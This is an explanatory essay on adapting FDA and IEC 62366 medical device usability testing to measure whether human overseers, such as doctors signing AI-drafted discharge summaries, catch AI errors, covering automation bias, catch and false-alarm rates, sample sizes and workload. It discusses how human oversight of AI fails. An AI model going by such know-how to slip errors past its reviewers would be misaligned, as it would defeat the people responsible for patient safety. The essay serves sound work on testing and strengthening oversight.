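# Using medical device usability methods to test whether human overseers catch AI errors

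## What it means to show that human oversight works

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, checks what an AI system produces or does and corrects or stops it when something is wrong. Many organisations rely on overseers as a safeguard, and some laws require them to. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. Few organisations have tested whether their overseers find the mistakes. To find out whether nurses, patients and other users can operate a medical device without harmful mistakes, its makers watch such people use it. Organisations can adapt that test to their AI overseers.

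Suppose a hospital doctor uses an AI system to draft discharge summaries, which list a patient's diagnoses and drugs for whoever treats the patient next. One draft lists a heart drug at 50 mg a day, but the dose in the patient's chart is 5 mg. The doctor reads the draft, edits a sentence about the follow-up appointment and signs the summary, which goes out with the wrong dose.

The hospital can truthfully say that a human oversaw the AI, but this could mean any of three things. The first is that an overseer was present, meaning that a named doctor opened the draft and signed it. The second is that the doctor had the means to intervene, because they had the chart to hand, could edit the text and had the authority to discard the draft. The third is that doctors in this position actually catch wrong doses. The hospital can show presence from a log, and it can show means by inspecting the software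 and the job description. But the signature helps the patient only if the third claim is true, and neither the log nor the inspection supports that claim.

Rules for oversight often require only that a human be present. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the province's purchase of AI scribes, which draft medical notes from consultations. During the purchase, evaluators had noticed inaccuracies in the notes from most of the approved vendors' systems. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, the audit recommended that clinicians confirm they have reviewed each note before it enters the record. This is sensible, but a clinician who missed a wrong dose while reading the note will still confirm the review in good faith. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that the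 mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control.

Human oversight works only if the overseer detects the error and also acts on it correctly. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, described a case in London in which a healthy man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, and an AI tool had produced a summary that falsely listed type 2 diabetes, probable angina, and several drugs and doses. His medical practice required a human to review every such document. According to a health service representative, the reviewer spotted the mistake and started correcting it, but then lost concentration and saved the original version.

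Human overseers sometimes catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after humans checked notes made by speech recognition. But nobody can tell from an overseer's signature whether they caught the errors in a note.

### Four outcomes of a review

Each item that an overseer reviews either contains an error or does not, and the overseer either acts on it or lets it through. That gives four possible outcomes:

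- a catch, where the AI output is wrong and the overseer detects the error and acts on it correctly;
- a miss, where the output is wrong and the error survives the review;
- a false alarm, where the output is correct and the overseer rejects it or changes it as wrong;
- a correct acceptance, where the output is correct and the overseer lets it stand.

The scheme comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from background noise. Gaube and colleagues describe the monitoring of AI systems in the same terms. Scoring has to depend on whether the overseer caught the particular error, so the doctor who tidied a sentence but left the 50 mg in place is scored as a miss despite making an edit. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a hospital trial in which clinicians edited 48 of 58 AI drafts but caught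 only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations.

When errors are rare, it is nearly useless to reduce the four outcomes to a single accuracy figure, the share of all items on which the overseer made the right decision. Suppose three overseers each review the same 1,000 draft summaries, 20 of which contain a wrong dose.

| Overseer | Catches | Misses | False alarms | Correct acceptances | Accuracy | Catch rate |
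|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything unread | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 98.0% | 0% |
| Checks doses against the chart | 15 | 5 | 49 | 931 | 94.6% | 75% |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 0 | 980 | 0 | 2.0% | 100% |

The overseer who reads nothing has the best accuracy. The one who does the job loses to that overseer because 15 catches add 15 right decisions while 49 false alarms take 49 away. In general,

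accuracy = (prevalence × catch rate) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false alarm rate),

where prevalence is the share of items that contain an error, the catch rate is the share of errors that overseers catch, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that they reject or change. With a prevalence of 2%, the whole difference between catching every error and catching none moves accuracy by two percentage points.

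The catch rate is not enough on its own either, as the bottom row of the table shows. An overseer who rejects everything catches every error but makes the AI system pointless. False alarms take time, and they can also do harm, because an overseer who "corrects" a dose that was right adds a new error to the record. A claim that oversight works therefore needs both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

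### Why reliable systems are harder to check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in the use of software that advises doctors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms. People act on wrong advice, as the doctor did with the 50 mg, and they overlook problems that the system has failed to flag, as the doctor would if the draft left out a drug allergy. The omission is probably harder to catch, since nothing on the page is wrong and the doctor has to notice what is missing.

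Even experts can miss AI errors. In an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category. Fluent writing may add to the problem. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* described notes in which a scribe had replaced a prescribed drug with one of a similar name, or had written that a doctor told a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had never prescribed. The notes read well, so a busy clinician skimming them could miss the errors. It is plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse than older kinds of software did, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

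A better AI system tends to make automation bias worse. Suppose a doctor signs 40 AI-written summaries a day and takes two minutes to check the doses in each against the chart. If one summary in 20 has a wrong dose, a careful doctor finds two a day, or one for every 40 minutes of checking. If the vendor improves the system until only one summary in 1,000 is wrong, the same doctor finds a wrong dose about once in 25 working days, after some 33 hours of checking. With other patients waiting, most people would start to skim, and it is hard to call that unreasonable.

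Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, make the same point without numbers, arguing that when a system performs well, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, this can become what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". Overseers will often see nothing bad happen even when they have missed an error, because the wrong dose is discovered weeks later in another clinic, if at all. Their skills can also fade. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and situations that require deep familiarity, which are the cases where oversight matters most.

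Patients can be safer even when the catch rate falls. Suppose the doctor caught 80% of errors with the old system and catches 20% with the new one. In 10,000 summaries, the old system produced 500 wrong doses, and 100 got past the doctor. The new system produces 10, and 8 get past. That is a large gain in safety, but nearly all of it came from the vendor reducing the system's errors. If the hospital had justified using the AI system by citing the doctor's review, it would now be relying on a safeguard that removes two errors per 10,000 summaries. It would not know this unless it had measured the catch rate again.

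### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four conditions a person must meet to be able to do that.

The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option" and gives no such power. The overseer also needs what the paper calls epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know what would avert it. The third requirement is self-control, the capacity to decide on an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep or a job so dull that a normal person's mind drifts can destroy this capacity. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. Someone who must file a report after every override may let a bad output pass to avoid the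 paperwork.

On this account, an overseer is effective only if all four conditions hold. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so "effective" ordinarily means effective enough for the setting, but they leave open how much is enough.

The conditions are useful for working out why oversight might fail, but much less useful as a checklist. An inspector can confirm a good part of causal power by trying the edit function. But epistemic access includes knowing that this particular dose is wrong, and a doctor who overlooks the 50 mg doesn't know that, regardless of training. The only way to find out whether the condition holds when it matters is to observe what the doctor does when shown a wrong dose.

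*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which shares some authors with the 2024 paper, puts more weight on results in its definition. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

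They distinguish three levels, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts good ones well enough that person and system together do better than either alone. The catch rate measures error detection. The false alarm rate, which is how often overseers interfere with good outputs, measures part of what synergy adds.

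Neither rate measures harm, though. An overseer who corrects 95 misspelt street names and misses five tenfold overdoses has a catch rate of 95%. The catch rate is evidence about safety only if the errors in the test could hurt somebody.

### Why medical device testing is a promising model

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking whether an organisation meets its oversight duties. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had adequate training and been warned about overtrusting AI, and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether they detect its errors, intervene when they should and override accurately. Langer and colleagues worry that the checklist may certify oversight that does not work,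 and that empirical testing takes money and expertise and may produce results that do not hold in other settings. They would like a workable combination of the two.

The burden is real, but medical device makers already carry a similar one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, focuses its recommendations in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* on critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* explains that when a new device involves critical tasks, the maker's submission should include a validation test. In this test, representative users perform those tasks with the finished design while observers record what goes wrong.

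This is an attractive model for AI oversight because it treats instructions, training records and users' opinions as insufficient evidence. A device maker has to watch people use the product, which tests the people, the interface and the working conditions together. The London practice, which had a rule that a human must review every document, shows why instructions are not enough. Training records show only that somebody attended a course, and users' own opinions are no better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising AI agents on coding tasks, participants were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal.

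For the hospital, this would mean placing a draft with a dose ten times too high among ordinary drafts, giving doctors their usual time and interruptions, and checking whether they correct the dose before signing. The device method will need adapting, because device makers use it to find design flaws and it isn't meant to estimate how often users fail. A hospital that wants a catch rate will need more reviews and more planted errors than a device test normally includes.

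## How medical device makers test for use errors

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse types in. If the nurse types 50 instead of 5, the pump works as designed but delivers ten times the prescribed dose. This is a use error, which the FDA defines as something a user does or fails to do that differs from what the maker expected, leads to a result the user did not expect, and did or could cause harm. An overdose caused by a stuck valve alone would be a device failure instead.

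The FDA recommends that makers follow a fixed series of steps to find use errors. They describe the users, the surroundings and the interface, analyse the risks, identify the critical tasks, run formative tests, correct the design and then run the validation test. Makers may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes, because the guidance is not legally binding. The agency issued the guidance in 2016 and revised it in August 2026 without changing the steps.

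### From users to critical tasks

The maker starts by writing down who will use the device, where, and what they will see and touch. In intensive care, a pump's users are trained nurses, but they work among other alarms and perhaps several models of the same device. At home, the user might be a patient with poor eyesight. The FDA counts the labels, instructions and training as part of the interface, along with the screen and buttons.

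Next, analysts do a task analysis, in which they split the use of the device into steps and ask what errors users might make at each one, why, and what harm could follow. The FDA's sample analysis of a blood glucose meter has seven steps. In the first four, the user inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood and waits. In the last three, the user reads the value, interprets it and decides what to do. A user who handles the meter perfectly can still be harmed by misreading the value. Most of an AI overseer's work resembles the last three steps.

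Analysts can also work forwards from each action to the harm it might cause (failure mode and effects analysis) or backwards from a hazard to the actions that might produce it (fault tree analysis). They search complaints, recalls and the FDA's database of reported problems for errors people have made with similar devices.

The maker records all of this in a table called a use-related risk analysis. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a presentation by two members of the FDA's human factors team, shows the recommended layout. Each row lists a task, a possible use error, the harm that could result, its severity, the measure that controls the risk and how the maker will check that measure. For the pump, a row might list entering the rate as the task, a misplaced decimal point as the error, an overdose as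 the harm and a dose limit in the software as the control. The last cell would refer to the test scenario in which nurses enter a rate.

Risk management normally combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For use errors, the FDA goes mainly by severity, because the probability is very hard to determine and makers discover many errors only when they watch people use the device. Whether a task is critical therefore depends on the harm an error could cause, including compromised medical care, and a maker can't drop a task from the list of critical tasks just because it expects few people to get it wrong.

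### Formative tests and corrections

Analysts often fail to anticipate use errors, so the FDA wants makers to watch real people use a device early in its development. In these formative tests, participants try a mock-up or prototype while the maker can still change the design cheaply. Participants may think aloud, and the facilitator may stop to discuss a problem. The maker's own employees may take part, although the agency warns that they may know the device too well or hesitate to criticise it. In the slide presentation *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, Israelski, the human factors director of the drug company AbbVie, says that five to eight people per user group are enough for an early test.

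The maker fixes the problems it finds and tests again until the design is ready. If it skips this stage and then finds design flaws in the validation test, the FDA considers that test formative.

For the corrections themselves, the FDA follows an order of preference from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices:

1. Make the design itself safe, for example by removing a feature that users select by mistake or using a connector that fits only the right port.
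2. Add protective measures, such as a physical guard, a warning screen or a low-battery alert.
3. Give users information, such as a caution in the manual, or train them to avoid the error.

Information and training come last because they depend on the user. The manual may be out of reach when somebody needs it, and people forget their training. The FDA guidance gives a hypothetical example in which users setting up a dialysis machine connect the fresh and used fluid to the wrong ports, because the connectors are identical and the containers look alike. In this example, the maker needs no further test of the fix if it fits different connectors that make the wrong connection impossible, but if it makes the labels more distinctive, it has to test whether users now get the connection right.

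A hospital rule that doctors must check every AI draft belongs at the bottom of this list, and so does the usual response when the rule fails, which is to remind doctors to check more carefully. If participants make errors on critical tasks in the validation test, a device maker that proposes a similar fix, such as better instructions or more training, must give the FDA data showing that the change reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

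### The validation test

The validation test has to meet four conditions:

- the participants represent the people who will actually use the device;
- they perform all the critical tasks;
- the interface represents the final design;
- the conditions are realistic enough to stand for actual use.

The first condition normally rules out the maker's employees. The FDA makes an exception only when all the users necessarily work for the maker, as with some specialised service staff. It asks for at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. Groups are distinct if they perform different tasks or differ in ways that would probably affect how they use the device. A test of a pump used by nurses and by patients at home would therefore need at least 30 participants.

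Participants should get the same training as real users, or none if real users would get little or none. The test should not immediately follow the training, because people forget what they learn. An hour's break is sometimes enough, but the FDA recommends a day or more in other cases, particularly where forgetting is a risk.

During the test, participants work as independently and naturally as possible. They may not think aloud, because users don't normally do that at the bedside. Participants have access to the instructions if real users would, but are not told to read them. The maker should include dim light, competing alarms or interruptions in the scenario if they could affect use. Rare tasks need particular attention if an error could do serious harm.

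The maker defines success on each task before the test. Observers then record participants' use errors, close calls, repeated attempts and signs of confusion. They time a task only if speed matters clinically, as it does with a defibrillator.

After the scenarios, the maker interviews participants using open, neutral questions such as "Was anything confusing?" The interviews can add to the observations but cannot replace them, because a participant may make several errors without noticing any and have no complaints. More often, according to the FDA, a participant completes every critical task correctly and then points out something confusing that could have caused an error. A few tasks are hard to test by observation. For example, a maker can't easily tell by watching whether a nurse knows never to use a device in an oxygen-rich room, so it has to ask.

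*A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* describes one such test. The researchers recruited 12 nurses from two hospitals in Tianjin, China, trained them on the pump and had them operate it in a simulated intensive care unit. They recorded failures, near misses, difficulties and requests for help, and interviewed the nurses. To justify the sample size, they cited earlier research in which five to eight participants could detect 80–90% of usability problems, but the FDA's rule calls for 15 participants.

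### Where the number 15 comes from

The FDA takes its main evidence for 15 from Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*. Many designers believed at the time that five users were enough for a usability test. Faulkner tested 60 people, with varying experience of computers, on a single program for filling in weekly time sheets. Faulkner then drew random sets of different sizes from the 60 and counted how many of the known problems each set had found. The FDA reproduces the results for 100 sets of each size:

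| Users in the set | Problems found by the worst set | Problems found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Groups of five users did well on average, but a maker runs the test only once and might get a group that finds only 55% of the problems. With 15 users, even the worst group found 90%. Doubling the number to 30 raised the average by only about two percentage points, so 15 seems like a reasonable number.

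Still, these percentages cover only the problems that the 60 people revealed. A problem that affects one user in 1,000 probably affected none of them, so missing it doesn't lower any set's percentage. The figures also come from office software, where a use error wouldn't injure a patient.

The underlying arithmetic shows which problems a small test will miss. If each user has a probability P of running into a problem, the probability that at least one of n users does so is

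R = 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

According to Israelski's table, a test with 15 users has a 99% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in four, and a 79% chance if it affects one in ten. The chance falls to 54% for a problem that affects one in 20, and to 14% for one in 100. A validation test with 15 people will therefore find most common flaws but is likely to miss rare ones, even if they are deadly.

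The FDA warns that such calculations assume each problem has a fixed, known probability that is the same for every user, and that problems occur independently of one another. It says none of these assumptions reflects the real world. For example, skilled users might seldom have a problem that affects most beginners. The agency considers it extremely difficult to find a formula for the statistically correct sample size, calls 15 participants a "practical minimum" and says some types of device may need more.

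In *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*, Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2014) go further and argue that setting the number of participants in advance can't guarantee a reliable assessment. They propose that makers decide when to stop testing based on the results as they come in. That seems right in principle, but in practice a fixed minimum prevents a maker from stopping after six people because the results look good.

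### Why the FDA sets no pass mark

The FDA regards validation testing as mainly qualitative. The aim is to find the part of the interface that led to an error, not to measure how often the error occurs or to meet a numerical acceptance criterion, such as 90% of nurses entering the rate correctly.

According to Israelski, some makers had tried to game numerical targets by claiming to have beaten them without explaining the risk that remained from the failures they had observed. Suppose 14 of 15 nurses enter the rate correctly and the other gives a tenfold overdose. That is 93% success, so a maker with a 90% pass mark could stop there. The FDA would want to know why the fifteenth nurse made the error and whether a different keypad would have prevented it.

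Cost also matters, because by Israelski's estimate a study would need hundreds or thousands of participants to support statistical claims the way clinical trials do. A test with 15 people provides very little information about a failure rate or a catch rate. The FDA has settled for a cheaper test with a different purpose.

The FDA expects the test to show no use errors that could cause serious harm and that a better interface could reduce or eliminate. It sets no pass mark, so even one such error can lead to a redesign. Several errors can be acceptable if no practical change would reduce them further and the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. In one of the agency's examples, several participants pricked a finger for a glucose test without first using a disinfectant wipe. They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection, but said "that's just not how I do it". The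 FDA concludes that changing the interface again would probably not help, and that the benefits of the meter outweigh the risk. That conclusion would be harder to accept if a doctor gave the same reason for not checking doses.

### An error from discovery to retest

The FDA illustrates the whole cycle with a hypothetical test of a device that uses an infusion set, the tubing that carries fluid to a patient. Users sometimes have to flush the tubing, and they must disconnect it from the patient first. In the example, three participants started flushing it while it was still connected.

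The observers saw the errors but could not tell why they happened. In the interviews, the three participants said the purge options on the screen had confused them. Two others, who had performed the task correctly, mentioned the same problem, and all five suggested ways to make the screen clearer. The maker redesigned the screen and repeated the test. In the second test, nobody made an error on the task or reported difficulty with it, and no new problems appeared.

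The two participants who got it right are the most instructive part of the example, because the interviews showed that they had struggled with the same screen and might well make the error on a busier day. A count of successes and failures would not have shown this. The FDA doesn't mention how many people took part, because its argument doesn't depend on the number. The screen was confusing and the maker could fix it, whether three people failed out of 15 or out of 40.

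Even if one user in 20 would still make the error with the new screen, there is a 46% chance that all 15 participants in the retest would get it right, so the clean result alone is limited evidence that the fix worked. The fix is convincing because the maker knew the cause of the error and removed it, and because participants no longer found the screen confusing.

### The international standard

IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for making medical devices usable and safe to operate. FDA's *Human Factors* lists it as a recognised standard, and other regulators recognise it too. The final check under the standard is called a summative evaluation, and it is meant to obtain objective evidence that people can use the interface safely.

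According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy that runs usability tests for device makers, the main difference from the FDA's approach is that the standard does not require a test with users. A maker may choose another method, such as an inspection by a usability expert, if it justifies the choice. A non-binding companion document, IEC 62366-2, says that a summative evaluation generally involves a usability test under simulated conditions. The institute also recommends such a test, since experts may think and act differently from the people who will use the device.

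The standard requires the maker to write a plan before the evaluation. The plan has to specify the methods, the part of the interface to be evaluated and the criteria for deciding whether people can use the device safely. These criteria can be descriptions of correct use instead of percentages, which is compatible with the FDA's request that makers define success on each task in advance. The standard sets no minimum number of participants. If the maker changes the interface after the evaluation, it has to evaluate again.

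The FDA's approach is the better starting point for testing AI overseers, because an expert can't tell by inspecting a review screen whether a tired doctor will notice the wrong dose on it.

### What changed in 2026

On May 29, 2026, the FDA finalized a second guidance document on how much of this work makers should submit when they apply to market a device. The 2022 draft called for validation data in the application for a new device with critical tasks. Under the final version, a maker can argue that the data are unnecessary based on the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls.

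According to Fiala and Maiorana, the maker of a new single-use lancet for drawing a drop of blood can submit a written rationale instead of test results. Using the lancet involves critical tasks, but it is simple and resembles lancets that have been on the market for years. They say a maker that replaces the monochrome screen on an infusion pump's programmer with a colour touchscreen has to submit a new validation test, because the interface is complex and has a history of use errors. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists other circumstances that favour a test, including novel technology and recent recalls that investigators attributed to use error.

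Specialists differ on how much this will change in practice. Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, welcomes it as formal acceptance of an argument that consultants had already used successfully. FDA Law Blog is more cautious and advises makers to have their test results ready, because reviewers expect to see them and will probably ask. Fiala and Maiorana confirmed that the three submission categories determine only what a maker sends to the FDA, not how it should design the test.

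On August 3, the FDA issued its revision of the older guidance. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, says the revision updates definitions, shortens the section on documentation and removes a sample report outline, which now appears in the May document. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency's expectations for validation tests have not fundamentally changed.

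Research Collective explains that "abnormal use" now means a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the maker has no further reasonable way to control through the interface. If hospitals borrowed this definition to test AI oversight, they might exclude results from doctors who knowingly sign drafts unread. But if doctors skip the check because they have 40 summaries to sign, the test should include those results, because the hospital can change the workload.

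The May guidance also contains an example that fits AI oversight badly. A maker improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract, without changing the interface, the users or the instructions. According to Fiala and Maiorana, the maker needs to submit only a short statement that the change does not affect human factors. That is reasonable if use errors come from confusing screens, but automation bias tends to grow as a system improves, so users can catch a smaller share of its errors even when the interface stays the same. A hospital that applied the same reasoning to its overseers would not retest them after the algorithm improved, even though they would need retesting.

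## Defining the overseers, their working conditions and their critical tasks

Suppose a hospital issues 50,000 discharge summaries a year. An AI system drafts all of them, and 2% of the drafts (1,000 a year) contain an error that could cause serious harm. Doctors check the 35,000 drafts for patients on the general wards, and discharge nurses check the other 15,000, which are for patients going home after short planned operations. Each draft gets one check. If dangerous errors are equally common in both groups, the doctors receive 700 drafts with such errors a year and the nurses receive 300.

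The hospital wants to find out how many of these errors its overseers catch. Like the maker of an infusion pump, it first has to describe these overseers and their work, because a test of rested doctors with plenty of time would reveal little about how well tired doctors catch errors with four minutes per draft.

### The use specification

A use specification describes who will use a product and under what conditions. For this hospital, it might look like this:

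| | Doctors | Discharge nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | 12 junior doctors on duty each day | 4 nurses on duty each weekday |
| What they know | Common drugs and doses, but often not the patient, whom a colleague treated | The usual course of each operation, but less about unusual drugs |
| What they see | The draft, with the patient's chart in a separate program | The same |
| How many drafts they handle | 8 each per day | 15 each per day |
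| How long they have | 4 minutes per draft | 6 minutes per draft |
| What else they are doing | Admitting patients and answering calls from the wards | Arranging transport and talking to waiting relatives |
| What authority they hold | They can edit, discard or delay a summary | They can edit the text or delay the summary, but only a doctor can change a drug or dose |

Most of these entries should come from contextual inquiry, the FDA's term for watching people do their normal job in their usual workplace and asking them why they do it that way. Hospital policy may tell doctors to check each draft before the patient leaves, but an observer might find that they sign all eight together at the end of the shift. The specification should then describe that practice, and the test should reproduce it, unless the hospital changes the practice first.

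The workload entries show whether reviewers have enough time for a proper check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, compares the review time available (C) with the time required, which is the number of outputs (V) multiplied by the time one proper review takes (L). If C/(VL) is below one, reviewers have to skip some outputs or review each one less thoroughly, and both make them less likely to detect an error. The hospital's doctors receive about 96 drafts a day. If fully comparing a draft with the chart takes six minutes, they need 576 minutes a day. Twelve doctors with 32 minutes each have only 384, so the ratio is two-thirds, and telling them to be more careful won't give them the time they lack.

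Patent offices provide some evidence of how time pressure affects reviewers. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* found that when patent examiners get a promotion that reduces their hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less likely to be valid. The examiners presumably have more experience by then, so experience doesn't seem to make up for the lost time.

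Overseers' authority also needs checking in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, published a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, calling for clearly defined and properly documented oversight. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist covers whether operators have the authority to override, suspend or disregard the system's outputs. In a 2025 report, the EDPS said that people often wrongly assume operators have the authority to decide. At the hospital, the nurses' authority over doses depends on whether a doctor answers the phone. If it usually takes 20 minutes to reach one, the specification should include that delay.

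Overseers also need to know what their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had graded student work. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the system's. They later agreed that this was inefficient and that they could not have finished. One participant knew that the task was to oversee the AI system but "reverted to old habits of grading exams".

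Some participants then chose to check answers with zero or full marks, because they expected the system to be least reliable there, while others suggested looking for students it had wrongly failed. The groups also discussed checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to grade. Several people felt bored, tired or useless. These are all reasonable responses to a vague job, and they could lead people with the same expertise to catch very different shares of the errors. But Faas and colleagues did not measure how many wrong grades participants found, and the 12 people were new to overseeing an AI grader, so the workshops can't show how much an unclear role affects performance.

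The hospital should therefore state what its overseers have to check. It could ask them to compare every drug, dose, allergy and follow-up arrangement with the chart and to leave the style alone. It should also say who is responsible for each draft. Gaube and colleagues used their template to document oversight of a hiring system and found that the system had two official overseers, each of whom might leave the responsibility to the other. The template also covers overseers' goals and priorities. If managers praise doctors for getting patients home before noon, the hospital should include that in the specification.

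An ordinary use specification may leave out some risks that are specific to AI. Rebecca Mathias and colleagues cover these in *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a practical guide that appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2026. According to TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), a summary from the lead researchers' university, they identify seven risks:

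- users misunderstand outputs, partly because the system is opaque;
- they trust the system too much or too little;
- they accept its recommendations uncritically (automation bias);
- they lose skills;
- the technology causes them stress;
- they start using the system for purposes outside its intended scope;
- they make errors after the system changes or when it has several operating modes.

The guide's recommendations include defining the users, the context and the division of tasks between people and the AI system. For the hospital, this means recording which version of the system writes the drafts and which documents it is meant to write. If doctors have begun using it for letters to nursing homes, a test with discharge summaries will not cover those letters. Mathias and colleagues based the guide on standards, research literature and discussions with experts, and have not yet tried it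 in pilot projects. The guide is a good source of questions for a specification but doesn't show which of the seven risks cause the most misses.

### Separate groups and suitable participants

Under the FDA's rule, the hospital's doctors and nurses are separate user groups because their tasks and knowledge differ. A doctor who notices a wrong dose corrects it, but a nurse has to find a doctor and persuade them to look. If the hospital pooled their results, a good catch rate among doctors could hide that nurses often notice wrong doses but can't get anyone to change them.

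It is less clear whether junior and senior doctors should form separate groups. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published research, found three studies suggesting that how vulnerable people are to wrong AI suggestions depends on their role and experience. Resident doctors and non-specialists, for example, may benefit from AI assistance but also accept it more uncritically. However, *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI systems that advise clinicians, cites evidence that expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias in routine tasks. With so little evidence, the hospital could include doctors of every grade that checks drafts, record their seniority, and separate them only if formative tests show that junior and senior doctors make different errors. Under the FDA's rule, each additional group would need at least 15 more participants, so splitting groups as a precaution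 soon becomes expensive.

Ability can also vary a great deal within a group. In many facial-recognition systems, software proposes a match and a person reviews it before anyone acts. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) examined how far people and algorithms agree on which faces look alike. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), the researchers gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared human judgments with those of six algorithms. People's ability to tell faces apart varied widely, and those with the highest scores were much more likely to judge similarity as the algorithms did. Agreement sometimes also depended on whether the faces were Black or white, but this varied by algorithm.

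Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today that an average person may be no better than a given algorithm, and that organisations need to measure how good their reviewers are. That seems right, but the study measured how often people agreed with algorithms, not whether they caught wrong matches. A skilled reviewer who sees faces much as the algorithm does may well confuse the same two lookalikes. The people who are best at a task may not be the best at catching an AI system's errors in it, so an organisation has to test how well its reviewers catch those errors.

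The hospital should therefore recruit participants from the full range of doctors who check drafts. If it asks for volunteers, it may get those keenest on safety. It should look at each doctor's results as well as the average. Suppose eight doctors catch 90% of the errors and another eight catch 30%. The average of 60% describes none of them, and a patient's safety depends on who is on duty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends giving oversight to people with the expertise to evaluate the outputs. To do so, the hospital could let only the doctors who catch the most errors check drafts, but it would then have to test the smaller team with its heavier workload.

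Researchers often study AI oversight with crowdworkers, people paid to do short online tasks, because they are cheap and easy to recruit. A crowdworker might notice that a summary contradicts itself, but probably won't know that 50 mg is a dangerous dose of a particular heart drug, and has never used the hospital's charting program. But crowdworkers may also have an advantage over doctors, since they have no ward to run and may guess that their job is to look for errors. The hospital therefore couldn't tell whether their catch rate was higher or lower than its doctors' would be.

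The developer's staff are poor substitutes for real overseers. They may know from months of testing that the system confuses two similar drug names, and check those names first. They also have an interest in a good result. Device makers normally exclude their own employees from these tests, but the hospital can't, because all its overseers are employees. It can still exclude the doctors who chose the AI system or helped to set it up.

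Even doctors from another hospital may be unsuitable as test participants. The FDA normally wants participants in US device tests to live in the United States, because clinical practice, units of measurement and language can differ elsewhere. Two hospitals in the same city can also differ, for example in their charting programs, and a visiting doctor who takes three minutes to find the drug chart will not check drafts the way the hospital's own doctors do.

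### The steps of a check

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the AI system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes. To plan a test, it helps to divide up the monitoring further, because a doctor who never opens the chart needs a different remedy from one who opens it and misreads the dose. Checking a discharge summary can be split into five steps:

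1. notice that something needs checking;
2. find independent evidence;
3. compare the draft with the evidence;
4. judge how serious any difference is;
5. correct the draft, reject it or escalate the problem to someone who can deal with it.

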